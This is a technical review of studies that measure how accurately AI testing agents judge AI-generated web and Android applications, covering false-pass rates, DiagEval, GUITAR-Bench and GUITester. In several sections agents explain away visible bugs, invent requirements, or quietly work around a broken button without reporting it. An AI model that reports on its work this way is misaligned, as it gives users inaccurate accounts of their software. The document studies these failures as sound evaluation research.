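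The audit covered 49 applications built by Lovable, a commercial service that generates software from written requests. Each application had 15 to 20 test cases, for a total of between 735 and 980. Three professional testers carried out every test case by hand, and a senior expert reviewed their results. The testers also scored each required feature separately, using tests they had designed themselves.

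The main results are an accuracy of 0.92 on test cases and a correlation of 0.85 with the experts' feature scores. Bian and colleagues also compared the share of test cases passed in each application and found a correlation of 0.81. Correlation is a weak check here because it ignores a constant bias. An agent whose pass rate was 10 percentage points too high in every application could still have a correlation of 1.

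AppEvalPilot seems to have had such a bias. It passed 74% of the test cases, while people passed 65%. An accuracy of 0.92 means that 8% of its verdicts were wrong, which is slightly too few to produce a 9-point difference. If rounding explains the mismatch, practically every error was a false pass, and the false-pass rate was about 23% (8 out of every 35 broken cases). The paper's conclusion instead gives the accuracy as 87%, which would mean that 11% of all verdicts were false passes, 2% were false fails, and the false-pass rate was about 31%.

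None of this shows in the feature scores, which averaged 0.73 for the agent and 0.74 for the experts, probably because of a second kind of cancellation. Some of the generated test cases were too strict, and the agent's leniency made up for them. In a gallery of research papers, for example, one test case required clicking a paper's title to open its details page, but users reached that page by clicking "Read more". A tester who follows the test case literally has to fail it, while one who is asked whether the feature works would pass it.

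Bian and colleagues also describe individual mistakes. On a travel blog, the agent passed a map because it was visible, although the requirement implied that it should also work. A playlist generator was supposed to return 10 to 15 songs, but the agent counted three and did not identify this as too few. In a spelling game, the agent judged the audio playback without access to the sound. In a space shooter, the scene had already changed by the time the agent decided to fire.

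### Stronger systems

An audit measures how an agent performs on the applications that people checked, and generated applications have improved quickly since. In WebGen-Bench's audit, people gave full marks to between 19% and 28% of test cases. *TeleGen* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which repairs an application using recordings of its internal behaviour, reached a pass rate of 76.2% on the same 647 test cases. When most features work, an agent has far more opportunities for false fails.

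Bian and colleagues also ran WebVoyager with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the combination that Lu and colleagues had used, on the Lovable applications, and its accuracy was 0.60. It passed 35% of the test cases, while people passed 65%, which means that about 35% of its verdicts were false fails and 5% were false passes. It recognised fewer than half of the working features. If only a quarter of the features had worked, and its error rates on working and broken features had stayed the same, its accuracy would have been about 76%. The different mix of features therefore explains part of the drop from Lu and colleagues' 86% to 94%, and differences in the tests and prompts may explain the rest. A later trial on labelled cases also found a lower accuracy for AppEvalPilot than its earlier 0.92.

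Newer audits have looked at stronger systems with stronger agents. Luo and colleagues ran WebVoyager on Qwen3.5-Plus. One annotator, who did not know the agent's verdicts, checked 30 of its passes and 30 of its fails, and agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the fails. At those error rates, the full 493 passes and 154 fails would include about 33 false passes and 21 false fails. Only about 7% of the passes would be false, but they would make up about 20% of the roughly 166 broken features. This second figure is the false-pass rate, and because the sample contained only two errors among 30 passes, its true value could be anywhere from about 3% to 45%.

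*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) includes a full table comparing human verdicts with the agent's, which the earlier audits lack. In its benchmark, a code-generation system extends the same application through ten successive requests, and WebVoyager, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tests the application after each one. Engineers labelled 300 randomly chosen runs from all the models tested, without seeing the agent's verdicts.

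| Human verdict | Agent: NO | Agent: PARTIAL | Agent: YES |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO (62 runs) | 48 | 7 | 7 |
| PARTIAL (26 runs) | 5 | 11 | 10 |
| YES (212 runs) | 4 | 4 | 204 |

Agreement is 87.7% and kappa is 0.72, both close to the values for DeepSeek-R1 in WebGen-Bench. But the agent there was too strict overall, and this one is slightly too lenient. It recognised 96% of the working features. Of the 62 broken features, it gave a full pass to 11% and a partial pass to another 11%. It was least reliable on the 26 features that worked only in part, and gave 10 of them a full pass.

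In total, 24 of the agent's errors raised the score and 13 lowered it, for a net increase of 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. The leniency is clearer on integration tests, which check whether a new feature works together with an earlier one. The agent scored the applications 5 points too high on these tests (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 9.1). When people ran the tests, the applications scored 72.0% on integration tests and 77.5% on tests of new features alone. The agent gave 77.0% for both, so it did not detect the difference in this sample.

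Even these figures may overstate how often the agent was right. The engineers judged 261 of the 300 runs from the agent's own screenshots and recorded actions, without repeating the test, and agreed with the agent on 95.0% of them. They opened the application only for the other 39 runs, where the screenshots were inconclusive, and agreed with the agent on 38.5% of those. Because these were the unclear cases, the lower rate does not apply to the rest. But an engineer who sees only the agent's screenshots can miss the same faults the agent missed. If the agent stopped at a success message, for example, the engineer cannot tell whether anything was saved.

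## Trials of testing agents on labelled cases

With a labelled set, people first determine whether each feature works in the running application, and researchers then run any number of judges on the same cases. An audit follows the opposite order. Because the number of broken features is known in advance, readers can usually calculate the false-pass rate even when a paper does not report it.

### Clicking against reading the code

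Li and colleagues built WebDevJudge-Unit, a set of labelled test cases, from 105 requests for web applications. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote up to five test cases for each request. Annotators tried every test case on a live page and recorded whether the expected result was achievable. They labelled 279 of the 502 cases achievable and 223 unachievable.

UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance agent that works from screenshots, judged these cases by operating the pages, while GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 only read the source code. The paper reports precision, the share of a judge's passes that are right, and recall, the share of working features that it passes. Together with the label counts, these determine how many false passes and false failures each judge made.

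| | UI-TARS-1.5 (operates the page) | GPT-4.1 (reads the code) | DeepSeek-V3 (reads the code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.1% | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| Precision | 82.4% | 72.1% | 69.6% |
| Recall | 70.3% | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| False fails among 279 working features (derived) | 83 | 28 | 18 |
| False passes among 223 broken features (derived) | 42 | 97 | 114 |
| False-pass rate (derived) | 19% | 43% | 51% |

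The agent UI-TARS-1.5 and GPT-4.1 have the same accuracy, but 17.6% of UI-TARS-1.5's passes are false, against 27.9% of GPT-4.1's. Of all the features tested, 56% work, while the pass rate is 47% with UI-TARS-1.5 and 69% with GPT-4.1.

The testing agent and the model that reads code err in opposite directions. The agent has to find the right control, operate it and recognise the result, and a mistake at any of these steps usually makes it fail a feature that works. In one published case, it overlooked a "regenerate" button that was visible in its screenshot and concluded that the task was impossible. The model that reads code doesn't operate the interface, so it avoids these mistakes, but it tends to pass broken features because it looks for code that seems to do the job, usually finds some, and doesn't see what happens when that code runs.

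One of the broken cases asks the tester to select an answer in a multiple-choice quiz. The page cannot import the quiz correctly, so there is no question to answer, yet the code for selecting an answer may be sound. About 15% of the broken cases have an unmet prerequisite like this one, and another 36% have an element that is present but does nothing. A code reader seems most likely to go wrong on these two types. Missing elements, which make up 31%, should be easier to spot. This is a guess, since Li and colleagues do not break down the judges' errors by type of defect.

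A few of the false passes may come from faulty test cases rather than missed bugs. In about 19 of the 223 broken cases, the annotators blamed the test case instead of the page. In one of these, the tester scrolls up to older messages in a chat, and the expected result is that the user is logged out. A fail is the correct verdict under the test as written, but a judge that passes the page has not missed a defect.

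### Equivalent features under another name

Both kinds of judge can also find the right evidence and still reject a feature that a person would accept. Li and colleagues describe an example from their main benchmark, WebDevJudge, which contains 654 pairs of websites. The two sites in each pair were built for the same request, and experts recorded which one they preferred. To guide the judging, a language model broke each request into about 30 yes-or-no checks.

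One set of checks required a row for grading "Demonstration", with that label and a set of stars. The website had a row labelled "Presentation", with a score out of five. The judges had instructions to accept an equivalent feature even if its text differed. The human accepted the row, but the language model and the agent both rejected it.

This false fail was partly the fault of the checks, because the model that wrote them sometimes turned a general request for "categories" into specific names that the user had never mentioned. More steps or better clicking would not have prevented it. In a similar case about a category called "Organization", GPT-4.1 recognised the equivalence, while DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS-1.5 did not. But a judge that accepts different names can also be wrong, for instance if the user needed separate grades for the demonstration and the presentation.

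On the full benchmark, the agent's scores agreed with the experts' preferences on 60.6% of pairs. GPT-4.1 reached 70.3% without operating the sites, and people reached 84.6%. GPT-4.1 had an advantage over the agent because it was given the code and a screenshot of both sites side by side. When it scored each site separately, as the agent did, it agreed with the experts on 60.9% of pairs.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

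Combining the two judges might help, since the agent misses working features and the code reader misses broken ones. For checks on interactive behaviour, Li and colleagues passed a feature if either judge passed it. For all other checks, they kept the code reader's verdict. Agreement with the experts' preferences rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a gain of eight or nine pairs out of 654 for each model.

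This rule was tested on preferences, where a false pass does little harm if both sites in a pair receive one. It looks worse on the labelled cases, because everything GPT-4.1 passes would still pass. At least 97 of the 223 broken features would therefore get a false pass, and up to 139 could. The table below assumes the two judges make their errors independently.

| Rule (all values derived) | False fails | False passes | Accuracy | s − f |
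|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 83 | 42 | 75% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 28 | 97 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Pass if either passes | 8 | 121 | 74% | 0.43 |
| Pass only if both pass | 103 | 18 | 76% | 0.55 |

The value of s − f determines how much of a true difference between two systems appears in their pass rates. Passing a feature when either judge passes it would shrink the measured difference more than using the agent alone. Requiring both judges to pass it would preserve more of the difference but fail more than a third of the working features.

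It may be better to combine the evidence by giving it all to one judge, as in *GLM-5*. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu et al., 2026) compared a judge that only read the code with one that also operated the application, using 412 requirements from 222 versions of games that people had built with AI agents. Most of the requirements came from users' complaints. For example, a complaint that the player fell through platforms became the requirement that the player can stand on them. Annotators confirmed that 323 requirements were broken and 89 were working.

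When OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol both played the games and judged them, it recognised 71.1% of the broken requirements and 92.1% of the working ones, compared with 63.0% and 91.0% from code alone. Playing the games exposed more defects without adding false fails, unlike in the trial of UI-TARS-1.5. Perhaps reading the code helps the judge locate controls, making it less likely to report a feature as missing when a click fails. The software connecting the judge to the games also paused them while the judge was processing, which avoids the problem AppEvalPilot had with a space shooter that kept moving.

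The judge still failed to recognise 29% of the broken requirements. Its false-pass rate may be lower, because it could also answer "unverifiable". The paper's headline accuracies, 81.6% with interaction and 77.0% without, are unweighted averages of the judge's accuracy on broken and on working requirements. Most of the requirements were broken, so the share of all verdicts that were correct is lower, about 76% with interaction and 69% without.

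Chi and colleagues also had models predict which of two websites a user would prefer, on 6,858 pairs. Operating the sites raised Google's Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with users' preferences from 65.6% to 69.1%, and more than half of that gain came from a single screenshot. For GPT 5.6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, none of the added evidence made a significant difference.

### How DiagEval re-examines a fail

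Another approach keeps the agent but questions its fails. DiagEval, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, starts only after an agent has failed a test case. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a compressed record of the run and looks for the likeliest of four sources of uncertainty:

- **Imperfect grounding.** The agent clicked in the wrong place or chose the wrong element.
- **Incomplete observation.** What it needed was further down the page, in a closed menu or on another tab.
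- **Faulty reasoning.** It misread what the interface showed, or gave up too early.
- **Runtime instability.** A timeout or a slow response spoiled the run.

The diagnosis determines what the agent tries next. DiagEval has three kinds of follow-up attempt, which it calls probes:

| Probe | What the agent does | Mainly used for | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Pursues the same aim through another control, input method or route | Grounding, reasoning | 0.60 |
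| Type B | Scrolls, opens menus or visits other pages to see more of the interface | Incomplete observation | 0.50 |
| Type C | Repeats the attempt under the same or nearly the same conditions | Instability, reasoning | 0.40 |

The last column gives the assumed chance that a probe fails even though the software works. A failed repetition therefore counts as the strongest evidence of a defect.

In one example, the agent was testing the saturation control on a picture-editing site. It clicked "Choose File", but no file dialog opened. It moved on to the saturation slider with no picture loaded and eventually reported a failure. The second model attributed the failure to the agent and chose three probes, all of type A. The first would find the upload button by its text instead of by fixed coordinates, the second would look for a sample picture, and the third would click the larger area around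 the button.

In each round, the second model picks three probes from five candidates, and DiagEval runs the most informative ones first. It keeps a score p for how strongly the evidence points to a real defect, starting at 0.5. After a failed probe, the score becomes

p_new = p / (p + (1 − p) × γ)

This is Bayes' rule, assuming that probes always fail on broken software. One failure raises the score from 0.5 to 0.63 for type A, 0.67 for type B and 0.71 for type C. The fail stands once the score reaches 0.7, so by this arithmetic one failed repetition (type C) or any two failed probes are enough. However, the paper's worked example, the video-clipping application with the dead upload button, continues to a third probe and ends at 0.89.

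A single successful probe ends the inquiry immediately with a pass. This follows from the view that one path to the goal proves that the goal is reachable. The method's own constants are more cautious, however. They allow a 20% chance that a probe seems to succeed on broken software, against 60% on working software. A success on the first probe would therefore leave the score at

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.25

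Hong and colleagues chose these constants by hand and warn that the score is not a calibrated probability, so the implied 25% chance that the feature is broken does not estimate the real error. But the stopping rule ignores the score after a success.

### What the second look changed

Hong and colleagues tested DiagEval on WebDevJudge-Unit and on 429 cases from RealDevBench, the set of software requests that Bian and colleagues compiled. The agent was AppEvalPilot, running on Gemini 3 Flash. On its own, the agent judged 69.9% of the WebDevJudge-Unit cases and 65.0% of the RealDevBench cases correctly. With up to two rounds of probes, its accuracy rose to 78.3% and 81.6%.

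The paper reports false fails and correct fails but not false passes, which can be calculated by subtraction. On WebDevJudge-Unit, an accuracy of 69.9% means 351 correct verdicts and 151 errors. Of the errors, 114 were false fails, so the other 37 were false passes. Adding the 186 correct fails to these 37 gives 223, which matches the number of broken cases. Some other rows of the published table do not add up this way, so the same calculation cannot be used for them.

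| | WebDevJudge-Unit, first run | After two rounds | RealDevBench, first run | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 78.3% | 65.0% | 81.6% |
| False fails | 114 | 46 | 132 | 50 |
| False passes (derived) | 37 of 223 | 63 of 223 | 18 of 91 | 29 of 91 |
| False-pass rate (derived) | 17% | 28% | 20% | 32% |
| Pass rate (derived) | 40% | 59% | 52% | 74% |
| Share of features that work | 56% | 56% | 79% | 79% |

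DiagEval never overturns a first pass, so the number of false passes could only rise. Each correct fail has up to six more chances to become a false pass, and one apparent success is enough. On WebDevJudge-Unit, 26 of the 186 correct fails became false passes.

The procedure still improves results on these two sets, and does more than make the agent more lenient. The value of s − f rises from 0.43 to 0.55 on WebDevJudge-Unit and from 0.41 to 0.53 on RealDevBench, so pass rates would show more of a true difference between systems.

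Whether the method also makes more verdicts correct depends on how many of the software's features work. On both sets, it leads the agent to pass about 24% more of the working features and 12% more of the broken ones. If those rates held elsewhere, the method would lower accuracy wherever fewer than about a third of the features worked. All three systems in WebGen-Bench's audit fell below that threshold, so the method might have lowered the agent's accuracy there. It should raise accuracy with today's stronger systems.

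The second round also adds more false passes than the first for each working feature it corrects from fail to pass. On RealDevBench, the first round corrected the verdicts on 62 working features and added 4 false passes, while the second corrected another 20 and added 7. The first round had already removed many of the easily corrected mistakes, leaving 70 working features and 69 broken ones marked as fails.

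AppEvalPilot was also more accurate on a weaker model with one round of DiagEval than on a stronger model without it. On Claude Opus 4.6 without DiagEval, its accuracy on RealDevBench was 69.9%, with 104 false fails and 25 false passes (the false-pass count is derived), at $0.385 per case. On Gemini 3 Flash with one round of DiagEval, accuracy was 78.6%, with 70 false fails and 22 false passes, at $0.183 per case.

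It is less clear how much better DiagEval is than rerunning the test. On WebDevJudge-Unit, the agent had wrongly failed 114 working features. One plain retry corrected 17.5% of these verdicts, and accepting any success in three attempts corrected 28.9%. A majority vote over three attempts corrected only 14.0%, which is unsurprising when the agent usually repeats its failure. Two rounds of DiagEval corrected 59.6%.

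But Hong and colleagues ran these plain retries only on working features, where a judge that passed everything would rescue 100% of cases. The comparison shows that the probes find more successes than plain retries do. It doesn't show which method gives more accurate verdicts overall, because it doesn't measure how often plain retries pass broken features.

When DiagEval diagnosed incomplete observation, it corrected 75.0% of the wrongly failed features on WebDevJudge-Unit and 60.3% on RealDevBench, mostly by looking at more of the interface. When it diagnosed instability, which calls for repeating the attempt, only 5.8% and 0.0% of the correct fails on the two benchmarks, respectively, turned into false passes. Repeating the same attempt seems to be the safest probe, perhaps because it gives the agent nothing new to mistake for success.

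### Why AppEvalPilot's accuracy fell

Bian and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 0.92 for AppEvalPilot, the same agent that scored 69.9% and 65.0% before DiagEval was applied. Sirui Hong and Chenglin Wu co-wrote both that paper and the one on DiagEval, so the lower figures come from a team familiar with the agent.

The agent's score dropped because it recognised only about 60% of working features, whereas it had recognised practically all of them in the earlier audit. Nearly all of its errors in that audit seemed to be false passes, at a rate of about 23% of broken features. Its false-pass rates were slightly lower this time, at 17% on WebDevJudge-Unit and 20% on RealDevBench. A different mix of working and broken features does not explain the drop, since with the earlier error rates the agent would have scored about 90% on WebDevJudge-Unit and 95% on RealDevBench.

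The trials differ in at least four ways:

In the earlier audit, AppEvalPilot wrote its own test cases for applications built by Lovable. The test cases on WebDevJudge-Unit came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the RealDevBench applications came from another commercial service, Atoms. The source of the test cases can matter a good deal. Bian and colleagues report that other agents improved by 0.17 on average when given AppEvalPilot's test cases.

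The audit's labels came from testers who carried out the agent's own test cases. For RealDevBench, Hong and colleagues had two test engineers judge each case independently and had the disputed cases run again. The engineers disagreed on 51 (7.7%) of the 662 cases in the wider pool from which the 429 came. That is too little disagreement to account for a drop of 27 percentage points.

Bian and colleagues ran the agent on a Claude model from 2025 or earlier, while Hong and colleagues mainly used Gemini 3 Flash. Switching to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 recovered only about 4 of the 22 points lost on WebDevJudge-Unit and 5 of the 27 lost on RealDevBench.

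Hong and colleagues allowed 15 steps per case on WebDevJudge-Unit and 20 on RealDevBench. The instructions published by Bian and colleagues require at least five steps and set no maximum. A tighter limit could explain the rise in false fails, but neither group varied the limit for this agent.

The papers measure the effect of only one of these four differences, the model, on this agent, so explanations based on the other three are conjecture. Familiarity with the application is one plausible explanation for the drop. Bian and colleagues gave the agent all of an application's test cases as one list, so what it learned about the layout in one test could help in the next. An agent that starts each case afresh has to learn the layout again each time, within a limited number of steps. Running the Lovable test cases one at a time, with a limit of 15 steps, would show how much of the drop this explains.

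## Experiments with planted defects

People who label features as working or broken can disagree or overlook bugs. Researchers avoid much of this problem by planting a bug in a working application. Because they know where the bug is and what it looks like, they can also tell how close an agent came to finding it.

Wang and colleagues tested agents on applications with planted defects in GUITAR-Bench, which appeared in November 2026. The agent gets a running application, a general instruction to explore it and report defects, and a budget of 300 actions. It gets no test cases, so it has to decide what to try and what should happen.

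### Copying real bugs

Bugs that a language model invents might not resemble the ones programmers make, so Wang and colleagues started from records of bug fixes in 22 open-source projects. They selected 3,595 fixes with effects visible in the interface. A model described a sample of these in general terms, producing 861 usable descriptions, and then grouped them into 26 patterns. In one pattern, a button is missing the code that should run when someone clicks it. In another, something covers part of an open menu.

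A model plants each defect by making a small edit to the source code of a new application, following one of the patterns. It also records the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see, and a short series of actions that should produce the symptom. Software performs those actions on a clean copy and on the defective copy, and another model compares the screens. The defect is kept only if the predicted symptom appears on the defective copy. Without this check, some of the bugs counted as missed might be edits with no visible effect.

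Two people then tried to reproduce each of 103 candidate defects by hand, and a third settled disagreements. This left 95 defects across 20 applications. Ten of the applications are open-source projects, and the other ten are AI-written imitations of commercial products such as Gmail and Notion. The imitations contain 55 of the defects and are similar to what code-generation benchmarks test. Of the 95 defects, 39 affect what the page displays and 56 affect how it responds to user actions.

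### Reaching, triggering and recognising

The main measure is recall, the share of planted defects that the agent reports. It ranged from 6.3% for ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Turbo to 72.6% for Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5.

An agent has to do three things to find a defect. It must reach a screen with the faulty element, trigger the fault by performing the right action, and recognise that the result is wrong. (Most display defects need no special action, since the fault is there as soon as the element appears.) Wang and colleagues measured each of these separately, and for Claude Code they multiply to the recall:

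0.947 × 0.878 × 0.873 = 0.726

They also ran Opus 5.5 in a simple harness of their own, which gives the model its three latest screenshots, its notes and a list of the pages it has visited. In both harnesses the agent sees only screenshots and clicks by screen position.

| | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Opus 5.5 in the simple harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reached, as a share of all defects | 94.7% | 83.2% |
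| Triggered, as a share of those reached | 87.8% | 81.2% |
| Recognised, as a share of those triggered | 87.3% | 61.5% |
| Recall | 72.6% | 42.1% |
| Never reached (derived) | 5 | 15 |
| Reached but not triggered (derived) | 11 | 15 |
| Triggered but not reported (derived) | 10 | 25 |

The percentages for the simple harness multiply to 41.5% instead of 42.1%, apparently because the count of defects reached omits one that was reported. The derived numbers include that defect.

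With the same model, Claude Code found 29 more defects than the simple harness, mostly because it recognised a larger share of the defects it triggered. At Claude Code's recognition rate, the simple harness would have found about 57 defects instead of 40, which accounts for 17 of the 29. Claude Code has its own planning and memory, so perhaps the model keeps better track of what it expected before it clicked. Other models did not benefit in the same way. With Claude Code instead of the simple harness, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's recall fell from 27.4% to 24.2% and GLM-5.3-Flash's rose from 18.9% to 23.2%, and both changes are small enough to be chance. A model's performance as a tester in one harness is therefore a poor predictor of its performance in another.

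With 500 actions instead of 300, recall rose by 3.2 percentage points for Claude Code and by 10.5 for Opus 5.5 in the simple harness.

Opus 5.5 achieved its higher recall in Claude Code with fewer reports. It filed 237 reports there, of which 31% matched a planted defect, and 383 in the simple harness, of which 11% did. An unmatched report can still be right, since the applications had bugs of their own. Wang and colleagues checked 20 of Claude Code's unmatched reports and confirmed 11 as real bugs. If that small sample is typical, roughly 70 of the 237 reports were false alarms.

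### Seeing a bug and excusing it

The failures of recognition are strange because the evidence was on the screen. In the examples given earlier, one agent saw a converter drop a Roman numeral and wrote that it "works normally", and another decided that a dialog stayed open so that users could create items in batches. In a third case, clicking a contact in an inbox opened the next person's conversation. The agent clicked "Alex John", got a chat with Taylor, and typed "Hello Taylor!"

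In each case the agent seems to have inferred how the application should behave from how it actually behaved. That is reasonable for an assistant completing tasks on a working website, but it can make a tester miss defects. The dialog defect is one of those in which the application fails to update or save something. The six models in the simple harness found only 8.3% of these on average. They found 38.9% of the defects in which a click leads to the wrong place, the type the agent missed in the inbox example.

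Agents missed other defects because they never triggered them. In one application, the "Create" button turned grey once a user typed anything into the search box. To notice this, an agent would have to start a search and then try to create something, two actions with no obvious connection. None of the six models found a defect of this pattern, and in 92% of the runs that reached one, the agent never triggered it.

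Eight defects have a symptom that appears only on a later screen. For example, in an imitation of a cloud console, a user creates a storage bucket called "far-demo-bucket", and the list of buckets shows it correctly, but the activity log on the home page shows the wrong name. Claude Code found four of these eight defects and 65 of the other 87. No model in the simple harness found more than two of the eight. Wang and colleagues call them the hardest kind for every agent, which slightly overstates the result. GLM-5.3-Flash did a little better on them than on the rest, and with only eight cases, chance could explain even Claude Code's gap. It is still plausible that these defects are harder to find, since the agent has to remember an action and check its effect somewhere else. Claude Code's recall barely changed with the number of clicks needed to reach a feature.

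### The same bugs escape everyone

All seven agents in the main comparison missed the same 18 of the 95 defects. If their misses had been independent, only about five defects would have been missed by all seven. The six models in the simple harness together found 53 defects, while Claude Code alone found 69. Combining their findings with Claude Code's raises the total to only 77.

Repeated runs of one agent also tend to find the same defects. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash four times in the simple harness. Recall in single runs ranged from 18.9% to 31.6%, and the four runs combined reached 45.3%. If every defect had the same chance of being found in every run, the combined recall would have been about 68%. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, combined recall was 35.8%, compared with 61% under the same assumption.

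Checking the result with another agent, or rerunning the same one, helps less than the agent's error rate suggests, and a majority vote will miss many of the bugs that a single agent misses.

### Why a miss is not a false pass

Claude Code missed 27.4% of the defects, but this is not a false-pass rate, because the agent had no test cases and could miss a bug by never thinking of the right experiment. A test case specifies what the agent should do and what should happen. If an agent with a test case cannot reach the feature, it will usually answer NO, which is the right verdict on a broken feature even if the reason is wrong.

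The closest thing to a false pass is a defect that the agent triggered but did not report. Agents in Claude Code failed to report 12.7% of the defects they triggered, compared with 38.5% in the simple harness. A written expected result should prevent some of these misses. If the test says that a conversation with Alex John should open, the agent is unlikely to greet Taylor. But a result such as "the new item appears in the list" would not help the agent catch the dialog that stays open, and an agent with a narrow check to complete may give even less attention to the rest of the page.

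An agent that lacks the requirement can repair a defect plausibly but incorrectly, as one example from Wang and colleagues shows. They gave Claude Code its own reports on the 69 defects it had found, and it fixed 67. One of the two exceptions was a "Reserve" button that did nothing. Claude Code made the button scroll to a list of rooms, but in the original application the button opened the checkout. Both behaviours are reasonable, and nothing in the report showed which was correct.

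### Turning requirements into code

Supplying the requirement can make detection much more reliable. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tests for four open-source applications: a document manager, an event planner, an invoicing tool and an online shop. Each test is a sequence of actions with an expected result after each one, and has one bug planted along the way. The bugs include missing buttons, wrong data, actions that do nothing and links to the wrong page. The researchers chose these types after reading a sample of the applications' real bug reports.

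Their agent, also called WebTestPilot, does not just look at the screen and give an opinion. It translates each expected result into a short program that checks values taken from the page. Suppose the agent adds a camera to a shopping cart, and the expected result is that the camera is now in the cart. WebTestPilot recognises that it has seen the cart page before and compares the two visits. Its program requires that:

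- every earlier item is still there with the same price and quantity;
- the camera's name and price match those on its product page;
- the subtotal has risen by exactly the camera's price.

A shop that added the camera but lost another item would fail this check, although it satisfies the written expectation. The program also leaves no room to dismiss a wrong subtotal as a design choice. The language model can still write the wrong program or misread a value, so the result still depends on its judgement, but at an earlier stage.

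In a comparison by Teoh and colleagues, WebTestPilot, running on GPT-4.1, found 96% of the planted bugs, and 96% of its alarms were correct. Its false-pass rate for the faulty step was therefore 4%, with an uncertainty range of about 1% to 10%. PinATA, an agent developed by Chevrot and colleagues, found 69% of the bugs. Only 26% of its alarms were correct, and nearly 200 were false.

Chevrot and colleagues, who developed PinATA, had reported quite different results from a trial with 113 test cases on three web applications. About 60% of PinATA's verdicts were right, and it passed up to 94% of the cases that should pass. The two trials are hard to compare, because Teoh and colleagues count an alarm at any step, while Chevrot and colleagues report verdicts on whole test cases. In the newer trial, even without any planted bugs, PinATA followed on average only 18% of each test before going wrong,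 so many of its alarms may come from screens it should not have reached.

WebTestPilot's results come from favourable conditions, since the tests state every step and expected result, and the bug always lies on the tested path. When Teoh and colleagues randomly deleted a tenth of the sentences from the test descriptions, the share of tests the agent completed on GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 70%. They don't report how many bugs it found after the deletions. Of the 23 bugs they recreated from real reports, WebTestPilot found 22 and PinATA found 15, which suggests that the main result does not depend on artificial bugs.

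### A description without a checklist

In *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the agent an intermediate amount of information, a document that describes the application's features and technical structure but doesn't list checks. Their benchmark, CATTest, contains 102 applications that Claude Code wrote using Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave Claude Code long, demanding requests instead of planting bugs, then used human testers and several AI models to catalogue the 190 bugs it had left behind. They found no bugs in 23 of the applications.

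The tester controls the browser by writing short programs, for up to 250 turns. It then passes or rejects the whole application and lists the bugs it found. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 42.6 out of 100 for bug discovery, roughly the average percentage of an application's known bugs that it reported. Over five runs it averaged 40.6, and in a single run without the document it scored 27.2. Knowing what the application should do evidently helps, even without expected results for individual actions. But some of the gain may come from the document's instructions for locating elements on the page.

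The agents appear better at judging whole applications than at finding individual bugs. The published rates imply that Opus 4.7 passed only 5 of the 79 applications with known bugs, but it also rejected 12 of the 23 clean ones. A tester that reports problems in almost every application will rarely pass a broken one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly every application with a bug but scored only 37.7 for discovery, so it often rejected an application correctly without finding most of its bugs.

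Hong, Zhang and colleagues also had Claude Code review the source code without opening the application. It passed one of the 79 faulty applications and none of the 23 clean ones (both derived). By contrast, on Li and colleagues' labelled cases, models that read the code passed 43% to 51% of the broken features. The results probably differ because the models were asked different questions. A model asked whether a particular feature works looks for code that implements it and usually finds some, whereas one asked to find bugs looks for suspicious code, which it also usually finds.

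Even with the document, Opus 4.7 could dismiss a visible fault. One application, a countdown timer made of flipping cards, showed two digits stacked on top of each other on each card. The agent counted about twice as many digits as there should have been but attributed the extra digits to catching the cards mid-flip. It confirmed that the cards flipped and passed the application, reporting no bugs. A screenshot taken while the cards were still would have shown whether the flip was the cause.

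The agent also invented requirements. After buying something from a gardening shop with no planted defects, it reported that the confirmation page still showed seven items in the cart. The cart emptied after one more click, and the document had never said when it should empty. The agent still kept the complaint, added that the stock count should have fallen, and rejected the application. It misjudged both the timer and the shop because it relied on its own idea of how such software behaves rather than on the evidence it had.

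### Blaming the application or the click

When nothing happens after a click, the agent also has to decide whether the button is broken or the click missed. In *GUITester*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with 26 real defects from 12 Android applications. They wrote 143 tasks, such as finding an item or deleting a note, that lead an agent past a defect, and told the agent to report anything that seemed wrong along the way.

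Most agents reported almost no defects. The best existing agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, found the defect in 16.7% of the tasks. Gao and colleagues describe two behaviors behind the failures. First, agents work around a fault without reporting it. If a button does not respond, the agent looks for another way to finish the task and never mentions the button. Second, agents mistake the fault for their own error. In one example, a "Clear Completed" command fails to remove finished items from a list, and the agent concludes that it clicked in the wrong place. Both behaviors make sense for agents that were rewarded in training for completing tasks.

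DiagEval has an agent work around faults when it re-examines a failed test. If the download button is broken but the agent downloads a résumé another way, a pass is correct when the requirement is that users can download a résumé, but false when the requirement is that the button works.

The researchers' own system, GUITester, detects a problem and identifies its cause in separate steps. After each action, one model checks only whether the screen changed as expected, and stops the agent if it did not. Another model then uses the recorded screenshots, with every click marked on them, to determine whether the agent or the application was at fault. A planning model adds small experiments to the task, such as entering strange characters into a search field. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B still doing the clicking, recall rose from 16.7% to 28.1%. When a defect counted as found if any of three attempts found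 it, recall rose from 27.0% to 47.9%.

The system more inclined to report defects raised new false alarms. It reported slow pages as broken, in one case because an article had not loaded after two waits of three seconds each. In a sports application it tapped "UFC", which is a mixed martial arts competition, and reported a faulty link when the mixed martial arts section opened. Waiting longer would prevent some of these false alarms, but Gao and colleagues point out that it would also hide momentary glitches.

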